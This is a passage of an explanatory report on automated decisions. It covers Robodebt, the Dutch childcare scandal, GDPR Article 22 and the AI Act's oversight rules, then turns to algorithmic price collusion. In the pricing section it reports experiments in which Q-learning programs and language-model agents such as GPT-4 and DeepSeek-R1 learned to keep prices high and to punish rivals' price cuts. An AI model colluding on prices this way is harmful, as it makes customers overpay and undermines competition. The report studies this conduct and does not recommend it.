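Officials chose to use that average as evidence of debt despite warnings that this might be unlawful. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that in January and February 2015 the Department of Social Services told the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme, that the law would need to change. On February 20 the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned the possible need for a change in the law. The proposal that later went to cabinet did not disclose the planned use of averaging, and a royal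 commission, a high-level public inquiry, found the proposal misleading.

The scheme continued for years after its faults became public. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Tribunals also rejected income averaging in numerous decisions, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

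Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It collected over A$750 million of that from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reports. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims the next year. In its 2023 report, the royal commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

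Senior officials still controlled the scheme. They had the warnings, the power to stop it and more than four years to do so. But the scheme allowed debts to go out without an officer checking the individual case. An officer who compared the student's payslips with her fortnightly reports would have seen that she owed nothing. Recipients had little control either, because some debts went back to 2010–11 and few people keep payslips that long.

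### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch tax officials, using software that helped select which parents to investigate, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered many to repay large sums. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Amnesty International reported later that year that the model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor, and that the officials who reviewed flagged applications could not see why an application had received a high score. Without that information, the officials could not use their formal authority well.

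After an investigation, officials demanded a full year's benefits back over small mistakes such as a missing signature. These demands came from a strict reading of the law, which courts upheld for years, and not from the model. A more accurate model would have selected fewer innocent parents, but the demands would have been just as harsh.

In *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe trace the scandal partly to political pressure in the early 2010s for efficiency and action against fraud. They also describe conflicting demands on Dutch welfare agencies today, which have to serve citizens while policing them, and consider individual circumstances while treating everyone equally. When politicians reward speed and fraud recovery, an official who spends an afternoon on one family's circumstances may look unproductive.

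After the scandal, the Netherlands created a public register of government algorithms and a watchdog within its data protection authority. Segeren and colleagues found that the watchdog initially had no formal powers in its coordinating role, so it depended on other regulators to act. They also see renewed political interest in efficiency, this time because of AI and staff shortages.

### Is human judgment any better?

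A serious objection to protecting human control is that people often make worse decisions than algorithms. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that simple statistical formulas could outperform experts at some predictions, and many experts reacted with hostility. *A Three-Dimensional Motivational Theory of Algorithm Aversion* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reviews later research on algorithm aversion, the preference for human decisions even when an algorithm is more accurate. In one study it cites, experts who ignored an algorithm's advice made worse predictions than laypeople.

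Sánchez reports that in a more recent trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4, now an old model, had a median score of 76% on complex written cases, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not test why the physicians gained so little, but they may have asked poor questions or rejected correct suggestions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later trial found a modest improvement with GPT-4, so the result may depend on how doctors use the model.

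In other tasks, people do better with software than without it. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each scan without AI. AI support also cut the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more in screening because a radiologist can quickly inspect a marked spot, while checking a full diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the evidence on automation bias.

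An accurate algorithm can also have the wrong objective, like the software that bought views for job advertisements. Sánchez describes software that predicted patients' medical spending so that American hospitals could choose who got extra care. Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill, so the software selected too few Black patients. Finding this problem required someone to ask whether spending was the right thing to predict.

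Human judgment is also more useful when a file leaves out something important. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, found it indispensable in ambiguous credit applications. For example, a loan officer can ask why an applicant's income fell last year, while a scoring model may only have the lower figure. But loan officers can also use that freedom to favour applicants who share their background, as many of the professionals in the European experiment did.

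A fair comparison therefore needs the error rates of the system alone, people alone and both together. If the system alone does best, making a person approve every decision is likely to add errors. People can still control the system's objective, test its results and hear appeals. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told *People's Daily* that decisions affecting life, basic rights or major public interests should always involve substantive human judgment, with enough time for it. A welfare agency, for example, could let software find possible overpayments but require an officer to check the payslips before the agency demands money from anyone.

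## Law on automated decisions and human oversight

Lawmakers can protect human control over automated decisions in three main ways: give people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision, require a person to oversee the system, or give those affected a right to an explanation and a review. The two rights are easiest to use for people who know that software was involved and have time to complain. A duty of oversight can also protect people who never complain, but only if the overseer catches mistakes.

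### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions based "solely on automated processing" in Article 22. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as a person's health, finances or performance at work. The article has four paragraphs:

1. People have a right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the example of software that automatically refuses an online credit application.
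2. There are three exceptions. The decision may be necessary for a contract with the person, a law may authorize it and provide safeguards, or the person may have explicitly consented.
3. An organization that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.
4. Even under an exception, the decision may not rest on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Safeguards are necessary in both cases.

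Paragraph 1 is worded as a right, but the EU's highest court treats it as a prohibition. A bank that automates its refusals without a valid exception therefore breaks the law even if no applicant objects.

The word "solely" is the weak point, because a company could add a clerk who approves whatever the software recommends. To prevent this, guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A clerk who has 72 seconds per loan application and accepts every score would probably not meet that standard. But a rejected applicant would have trouble proving this, because she can't see how long the clerk spent on her file.

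### When a credit score is a decision

The main case on Article 22 is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and wanted it to erase some that she said was incorrect. The agency told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that lenders made the actual decisions.

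The Court disagreed. Article 22 applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling, and its effect was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

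The Court also wanted applicants to be able to get an explanation of their score. If the bank alone were treated as making a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank usually couldn't because it doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. If one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores and another refuses 60, the score looks like a decision at the first bank and more like advice at the second, even though the agency calculates it the same way for both. The Court set no percentage. The refusal rate is also imperfect evidence, since a careful clerk might agree with a very accurate score 98 times out of 100. It would be more useful to know whether the clerk considers anything else and what happens when the score is wrong.

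The judgment did not ban credit scores. It left the German court to decide whether German law on scoring qualified as an exception. That court had serious doubts, because the law regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

### Proposals to loosen Article 22

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR on November 19, 2025 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). This bill is separate from the omnibus law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. It would have replaced the right in Article 22 with a list of conditions under which organizations may automate decisions. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees' interests in Brussels, saw this as a move away from a general ban. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) also criticized the change.

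Member states resisted the new structure. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop it. The Council of the EU's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the next version kept the prohibition with limited exceptions.

However, the April version would loosen the exception for contracts, so that a company would not have to show that software was the only possible way to make the decision. This matters a great deal for loans, because a clerk can nearly always assess an application, and on a strict reading of "necessary" that could rule out the exception. Applicants would keep the right to human intervention, but more of them would have to ask for it after a refusal.

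The EU member states agreed on their position on October 21, 2026, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had not yet settled its own position. The current Article 22 applies until the two agree on a new law.

### The British and Chinese versions

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A company may now make most significant decisions by software alone if it tells people about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Strict limits remain mainly for sensitive data. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and ministers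 can specify what counts as meaningful.

For an ordinary bank loan, the British and EU rules may lead to similar results, since an EU bank can often argue that it needs the decision for a contract. The difference is larger for a credit agency that has no contract with the people it scores. In the EU it may need their explicit consent or a law authorizing the scoring, while in Britain it could rely on its legitimate interests. British courts also don't have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, which came after Brexit.

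Article 24 of China's 2021 Personal Information Protection Law requires organizations that automate decisions to make those decisions transparent and the results fair. If a decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made only by automated means.

Article 24 is stronger than the GDPR in one respect, because it contains no exception for contracts or consent. But it leaves "major effect" undefined and doesn't specify what must happen after someone refuses. A lender might treat the refusal as a withdrawn application, which would make the right useless to anyone who needs the loan.

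### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act relies on oversight more than refusal. Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the design must enable the overseer to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally,
- stay aware of automation bias,
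- interpret the output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse the output, and
- stop the system safely.

The developer can build some safeguards into the product, such as a stop button, and leave others to the organization that uses it. Under Article 26, that organization must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For a credit-scoring system, the developer might have to display the main factors behind each score, while the bank would have to train its clerks and let them overrule the score. These duties start in December 2027 for credit scoring.

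Of the conditions for real control, the Act covers information, competence and power fairly well. It is weaker on time, which it covers only indirectly through "support", and on protecting overseers from penalties for overriding the system. For example, a bank could give its clerks a working override button and still lower their performance ratings for using it. The Act also sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

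A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a list. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4%. But if both fall for the same resemblances, the figure could be as high as 20%, so the second checker might catch almost none of the first one's mistakes.

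### What counts as a useful explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice explained what an organization must tell people about automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too weak. The agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". But the information it sent her suggested her credit was very good, which could not explain the refusal.

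An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. When the woman tried to enforce that ruling, an expert proposed that the agency disclose her data, its formula, the value it gave her for each factor and the ranges within which people received the same value. The expert also proposed a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

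The Court of Justice has held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and clear. A complex formula is not enough, because most people can't understand it, and neither is a detailed account of every step. An organization can't use the complexity of its system as a reason not to explain. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

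The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the woman how different data would have changed the result. Suppose an agency uses this invented formula, with a pass mark of 200:

score = 0.1 × monthly income in euros + 5 × years at address − 40 × missed payments

Anna, an applicant, earns €2,000 a month, has lived at her address for four years and has one missed payment on record. Her score is 200 + 20 − 40 = 180, so she fails. Without the missed payment she would have scored 220 and passed. If the missed payment is a mistake, this comparison shows her what to challenge, which she might not have worked out from the formula.

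The method also has limits. Anna would have passed with €200 more a month or after four more years at the same address. An agency that mentions only her income would be telling the truth but hiding the other factors, including the false record. An explanation of one decision also can't show whether the system treats groups fairly. Anna would need results for many applicants to find out whether it penalizes, for example, immigrants who have moved recently.

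Trade secrets do not automatically defeat the right. An agency that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides what the person may see. The Court held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which normally denied access when it would reveal a business secret.

France goes further for decisions by public authorities, according to Zhang Qingbo (2025) in *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应* ("Legal risks of digital government regulation and responses to them"). On request, an agency must reveal which data it used, where the data came from, how much weight each factor had in the person's case, and how far the algorithm influenced the decision.

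### One rejected loan under EU and Chinese rules

Suppose Anna applies online for a €5,000 loan in Vienna, and the bank's software refuses her within a minute because of the agency's score. A Chinese bank also refuses Li, an applicant in Hangzhou with the same false record. The table shows what each applicant can demand.

| Step | Anna in the EU | Li in China |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Notice that software will decide, with basic information about how | Notice of how the bank will use her data, and a transparent decision process |
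| Checking the data | A copy of her data and correction of errors, from the bank and the agency | A copy and correction, including two free credit reports a year |
| Asking why | An explanation of how her data led to the result | An explanation, if the decision has a major effect on her |
| Asking for a person | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | A right to refuse a decision made only by software, if it has a major effect on her |
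| If the bank won't cooperate | A complaint to the data protection authority, or a lawsuit | A complaint to the authorities, or a lawsuit |

Anna should start with the agency, because the bank may not know how her score was calculated. If the bank almost always follows the score, the SCHUFA judgment requires the agency to explain the score. Once the agency deletes the false record, she can ask a person at the bank to look at her application again.

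The bank might reply that Article 22 doesn't apply because a clerk approved the refusal. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which was due to apply from November 20, 2026, largely closes that gap. It gives borrowers a right to an explanation and a human review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of their data, even if a clerk made the final decision.

Li must first show that the refusal had a major effect on her. If she disputes the record, the credit agency or the company that supplied it has 20 days to investigate and reply. China's 2020 rules on banks' internet loans also require human review to supplement automatic approval. But each bank defines what triggers a review, so Li can't be sure that her complaint will lead to one. Neither woman has a right to the loan, and a reviewer who considers the corrected file may still refuse it.

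### Can a citizen refuse an automated fine?

Automated decisions are harder to refuse when they come from the state, because citizens can't switch to another provider. Hao describes a dilemma in Chinese law. Preventing citizens from refusing an automated penalty may conflict with Article 24, but if they refuse it and an officer then imposes a new one, the new penalty may violate Article 29 of the Administrative Penalty Law, which forbids fining someone twice for the same offence. The conflict is greatest when the officer and the software reach different results. Hao would extend Article 24 so that it clearly covers government decisions.

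Zhang thinks citizens can already rely on Article 24 against the government. The text supports this, since the law applies to state agencies unless a special rule displaces it. But Zhang would let citizens refuse an automated decision only above a threshold, such as a fine over a set amount, the closure of a business or the loss of the right to work in an occupation. For all automated penalties, the system should send the citizen the proposed decision with the facts and legal basis, and an official should consider any reply before the decision becomes final.

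This order of events largely resolves Hao's dilemma. Suppose a camera system proposes a fine of 200 yuan and the driver objects. If an officer reviews the case before the fine takes effect, the driver faces only one penalty. A double fine is mainly a risk when the system has already imposed its fine and the agency doesn't withdraw it before issuing another.

Zhang also warns that officials who trust a system may assume it has already notified the citizen and heard their side. If every official assumes this, the right to respond gives citizens little protection.

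### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required meaningful human input. Green argues that all of them depend on people to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people do badly.

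More seriously, Green argues that these rules can make matters worse. An agency that wants to use a flawed or controversial system can promise that an official will make the final decision, and the promise makes the system seem acceptable without fixing it. If harm follows, the agency and the supplier can blame the official. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over.

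A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how this can happen. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Federal investigators blamed Vasquez's inattention but also criticized Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to grow complacent.

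Green's review shows what governments require. He relies on other research for how often their reviewers fail, and the evidence on automation bias is mixed. His argument also applies less to reviews that a citizen requests. Anna, for example, can give the reviewer proof that she paid on time, which a clerk who checks every score would never see.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would review the case before the agency could adopt the system. An agency could collect such evidence by planting known errors in reviewers' ordinary work and removing them before they affect anyone. If reviewers caught 40 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably be between 30% and 50%. The agency would also need to measure how often reviewers reverse correct decisions, since they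 can introduce more errors than they correct.

The alternative is to ban certain uses. Zhang would not let software order detention or make decisions that require discretion. Germany already prohibits fully automating discretionary decisions, and Finland allows automated decisions only where officials can write the rules in advance, which excludes machine learning. Such bans are easier to enforce than a standard of "meaningful" oversight, but they also block systems that might decide better than officials do.

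A ban based on the type of software can also miss the worst cases. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, so a ban on machine learning would not have stopped it. Green's proposal might have stopped it, because the government would have had to defend income averaging publicly despite its own officials' legal warnings.

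## Effects on markets: prices, correlated errors and their regulation

An official who reviews decisions one at a time can't see a harm that arises only from many decisions together. In markets, algorithms that work as intended can do harm in three ways. Competing sellers' software can set prices above the competitive level, with or without an agreement between the sellers (*algorithmic collusion*). A seller can use data about each customer to charge some of them more (*personal pricing*). And organizations that rely on the same or similar models (*monoculture*) tend to make the same mistakes.

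### How software learns to punish a price cut

If two shops sell similar goods, each might earn 20 a day at competitive prices and 30 at the prices a single owner of both would choose. At their current prices, each earns 28. A shop that undercuts its rival might earn 35 for a day, a gain of 7. But if the rival then cuts its own price, so that both earn only 20 the next day before prices recover, the first shop loses 8. It is therefore better off not undercutting, and customers keep paying the high price.

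Economists measure how far such prices are from competition with a profit index:

Δ = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

For the two shops, this index is (28 − 20) / (30 − 20) = 0.8, where 0 means full competition and 1 means monopoly profits. A high index doesn't prove collusion, because the software may have failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. Researchers also have to find out what happens after a price cut.

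Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, did this in simulated markets. Their sellers used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price it could charge. In the basic version, a situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices, that makes 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell contains an estimate of the present and future profit from charging that price in that situation, and the program updates one cell after every period:

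new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the weight of new experience, and δ, which was 0.95, is the value of profit one period later compared with profit now. In outline, punishment can emerge as follows:

1. Both programs begin with random prices and record the profits.
2. One program cuts its price and earns more at once, so its estimate for cutting rises.
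3. The other program sells little when it charges a high price against a low one, so it learns to answer a low price with a low price.
4. A cut now leads to a situation in which both prices are low. The best estimate for that situation is poor, and through δ it pulls down the estimate for cutting.
5. As the programs make fewer random choices, they settle on high prices and cut them only in response to a cut.

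Once the programs had settled, the researchers forced one of them to lower its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, for example by about 13%, from 1.78 to roughly 1.54, whether the first cut had been large or small. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The program forced to cut its price ended up worse off in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3–4% of its long-run profit. After a small cut, both programs' prices fell even further before recovering, which would be odd if prices were just drifting back to their old level.

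The profit index was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish rivals, earned little more than competitive profits. Together with the forced cuts, this is good evidence that punishment kept prices high. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they could communicate only through prices.

### Do laboratory settings favour collusion?

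The programs learned very slowly, taking an average of 850,000 periods to settle in one typical setting. For a shop that changed its prices every hour, that would be 97 years. Calvano and colleagues had deliberately let the programs experiment widely, and prices began to rise long before the programs settled. Even so, a business would lose money while its software tried out thousands of bad prices.

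In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) argue that simulations of Q-learning pricing algorithms are weak evidence about real cartels. Q-learning finds collusive prices too slowly to matter to a firm. The simulated competitors also have to use the same program, settings and list of prices, and start at the same moment, even though the first alternative the researchers tried earned more. Firms that synchronized their software this closely would probably need an explicit agreement, which is already illegal. The researchers see no reason yet for authorities to be especially suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where firms use them to carry out a cartel or write them with collusive intent.

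This objection is strong against Q-learning but less reassuring in general, because other programs behave differently. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had seven standard learning programs compete in pairs over ten million periods. All sellers offered identical goods and the cheapest got every customer, so there was a strong incentive to undercut. Of the 21 pairings that did not include a program called UCB, 20 ended with competitive prices. When two copies of UCB competed, however, prices stayed close to the maximum. Whether customers overpay can therefore depend on a technical choice that firms may have made without considering collusion.

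### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market concerns German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations did not disclose whether they used it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had to infer this from their behaviour. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, explains that they looked for sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, how it responded to oil prices, and how it responded to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these measures fell within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

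Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. For example, a station on a road that is getting busier might both buy software and earn more. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a stand-in for support from headquarters, which is less likely to depend on conditions at any one station.

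They found that adoption raised margins, the difference between price and cost, by roughly 15% on average. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. If the software only helped stations predict demand, those without competitors should have gained too. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in places where none did. Stations in fully adopting markets also became quicker to match a rival's price cut, but no quicker to match an increase.

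A 40% higher margin raises the price by much less than 40%. If a station earns 10 cents on a litre that costs €1.50 (invented figures), the driver pays 4 cents more, or less than 3%. Because the study can't identify the software, it is unclear whether neighbouring stations bought it from one supplier that used data from all of them or from several suppliers whose programs learned separately. These cases would need different remedies, so Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software stations use. Germany makes stations publish their prices, which helps drivers compare them but also lets each station's software detect a rival's price cut immediately.

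### Language models as sellers

Language models skip the long learning period because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each copy received up to 100 periods of data on prices and its own sales, and could leave notes for itself. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

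The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. In one, they told the model not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the other, they reminded it that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to clearly higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. A manager could easily write either instruction without intending to overcharge anyone.

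The models' notes occasionally mentioned price wars, nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether the notes affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation and replaced a model's plan with a sentence such as "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price". The model then charged substantially more than it had with its original notes. Later tests with the much newer GPT-5.2 also produced high prices.

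But two identical models are an easy case. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied the sellers. A "patient" seller was instructed to maximize long-term profit, while a "short-sighted" one focused on immediate profit.

| Competing sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
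| Two models with unequal access to data | 7% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller patient model | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Most differences between sellers made high prices harder to sustain, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller did not help buyers either, although the models took longer to coordinate. Different software or more competitors therefore do not always protect buyers.

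Prices also depend on how a firm connects the model to the market. Bichler and colleagues found that models kept prices high when they chose a new price every period and saw the full record of rivals' prices. When two models instead saw summaries of their own profits and assigned probabilities to many prices at once, competition between them pushed prices down towards the competitive level. In some mixed markets, one model held a high price while the other repeatedly charged slightly less, and both earned more than they would have under competition. An inspector who read only the models' instructions would miss these effects.

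These experiments show that collusion without an agreement is possible using software that firms can already buy, but they can't show how common it is. Real markets have new competitors, changing costs and customers who complain, and the German study covers only one unusually transparent industry.

### Why competition law looks for an agreement

In most countries it is illegal for competitors to agree on prices, but it is legal for a firm to charge a high price because it expects its rivals to do the same. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires a "contract, combination or conspiracy", and EU law requires an agreement or a "concerted practice". Two petrol stations whose owners watch each other's signs and never talk are normally within the law. Clark and Ershov point out that the same is true of two stations whose programs learn to do this.

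This rule is sensible because a court can't easily tell whether high prices come from coordination or from high costs, and it can't order a shopkeeper to forget a competitor's prices. Evidence of a meeting or a message avoids both problems. A person's pricing strategy is also hidden, but investigators can test a program's strategy, for example by simulating a rival's price cut and observing whether the program retaliates. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could use such tests before a program goes on sale. Tests of language models would have to include the firm's own instructions and data, because small changes in either can alter the result. Authorities would also need to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition, since a competitive shop also matches a rival's lower price.

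Competitors can also coordinate through a third party, which can be illegal even if they never contact each other. *Platform Algorithm Abuse in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Fu, 2025) describes the case of E-turas, a Lithuanian travel booking site. In 2009 the site sent travel agencies a message about capping their online discounts at 3%, and none of them objected. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in the coordination unless they had distanced themselves from it.

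Since 2022, China's Anti-Monopoly Law has explicitly forbidden firms to use data, algorithms or platform rules to engage in monopolistic conduct. The ban clearly covers cartels run by software, but it doesn't settle whether coordination that programs learn by themselves counts as a "monopoly agreement". Fu considers Chinese law still poorly equipped for such cases.

### The RealPage case

RealPage sells software that gives landlords daily rent recommendations. Landlords gave the company confidential data on their leases, which it used in recommendations to their competitors. According to the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The cost of anticompetitive pricing algorithms in rental housing* (2024), landlords used RealPage's software for nearly one in four rentals in apartment buildings.

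Estimates of the cost to tenants vary. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated it at an average of $70 a month for each apartment in a building that used pricing software, and more than $3.8 billion in total in 2023 (NLIHC, *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*). *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) used rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 to estimate a cost of $25 a month for each of 4.2 million apartments, or about $1.3 billion a year. The data fitted better with a model in which landlords with the same software maximized their joint profits than with one in which each acted alone.

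Calder-Wang and Kim also found that landlords with the software adjusted faster to the market, charging less in downturns and more in recoveries. This is a benefit because a landlord who lowers the rent quickly in a recession fills apartments that might otherwise stand empty. But software could do this with public information and data on the landlord's own vacancies, so the benefit is not a strong argument for sharing competitors' confidential data.

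The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025) reported that a monitor would supervise the company for three years. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Fortune (2025). National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists the main terms:

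- The software may not use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old.
- The models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices.

The Department of Justice told the court that RealPage also may not collect confidential data through market surveys by telephone or email, or discuss pricing strategies based on such data with groups of landlords. A judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (MLex, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, 2026). The same court approved separate settlements with two large landlords, Greystar in March (Fowler, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*, 2026) and LivCor by July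 (Mealey's, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*, 2026).

The terms fit the alleged problem well, because a model limited to old, statewide data can't reveal to a landlord what the building next door charged yesterday. The experiments by Keppo and colleagues give some support for restricting data, since prices rose much less when one seller had less information about its rival. But the settlement binds only one supplier and leaves no court ruling on whether using common software amounts to an agreement. It also doesn't stop landlords' programs from learning to coordinate through advertised rents.

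### State laws on common pricing software

New York and California responded with their own laws in 2025. New York's law bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly following recommendations from software that collects and analyses data from several landlords to coordinate their rents. The law treats doing so as an agreement not to compete, so a tenant or prosecutor doesn't have to find evidence of one.

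California's law, Assembly Bill 325, has covered all industries since January 1, 2026. It concerns "common pricing algorithms", which are methods used by two or more people that rely on competitors' data to influence a price. A firm may not use or distribute such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coerce another firm into adopting the algorithm's recommendations. The law also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to rule out at the outset that the firms acted independently.

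California's definition isn't limited to confidential data, as the RealPage settlement is. But outside cases of coercion, the plaintiff must eventually prove a conspiracy. If two Californian petrol stations bought different programs that learned to punish each other's price cuts, as Calvano's did, the new law would probably not apply to them.

### Personal pricing: who gains and who loses

A single shop can charge its customers personalized prices, whereas collusion requires more than one seller. But personalized pricing affects a market more when many shops use the same data, because customers then can't avoid it by shopping elsewhere.

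Three customers are willing to pay 10, 8 and 5 for a product that costs the seller 2 per unit. If everyone has to pay the same price, the most profitable price is 8, at which two customers buy and the seller earns 2 × (8 − 2) = 12. The customer who would have paid 10 keeps a benefit of 2, and the one who would have paid 5 goes without. A seller who knew exactly what each customer would pay could charge 10, 8 and 5 and earn 8 + 6 + 3 = 17. All three customers would then get the product, but the seller would keep the whole benefit.

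Real sellers know much less, so they often have to leave customers some of the benefit. In an experiment with the recruitment site ZipRecruiter, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra estimated that personal prices would raise its profit by 19% compared with the best single price. Customers as a group would lose 23% of their benefit. More than 60% of them would still pay less than under the single price, and the losses would fall on a smaller number who would pay much more. ZipRecruiter's customers were businesses, and smaller firms tended to get the lower prices. With groceries or medicine, the people who can least easily shop elsewhere might pay the most.

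Competition can reverse the result for firms. If two shops each know which customers prefer the other shop, each can offer those customers discounts without lowering its price for everyone else. Both may then earn less than if neither had the data.

### Evidence that sellers do it

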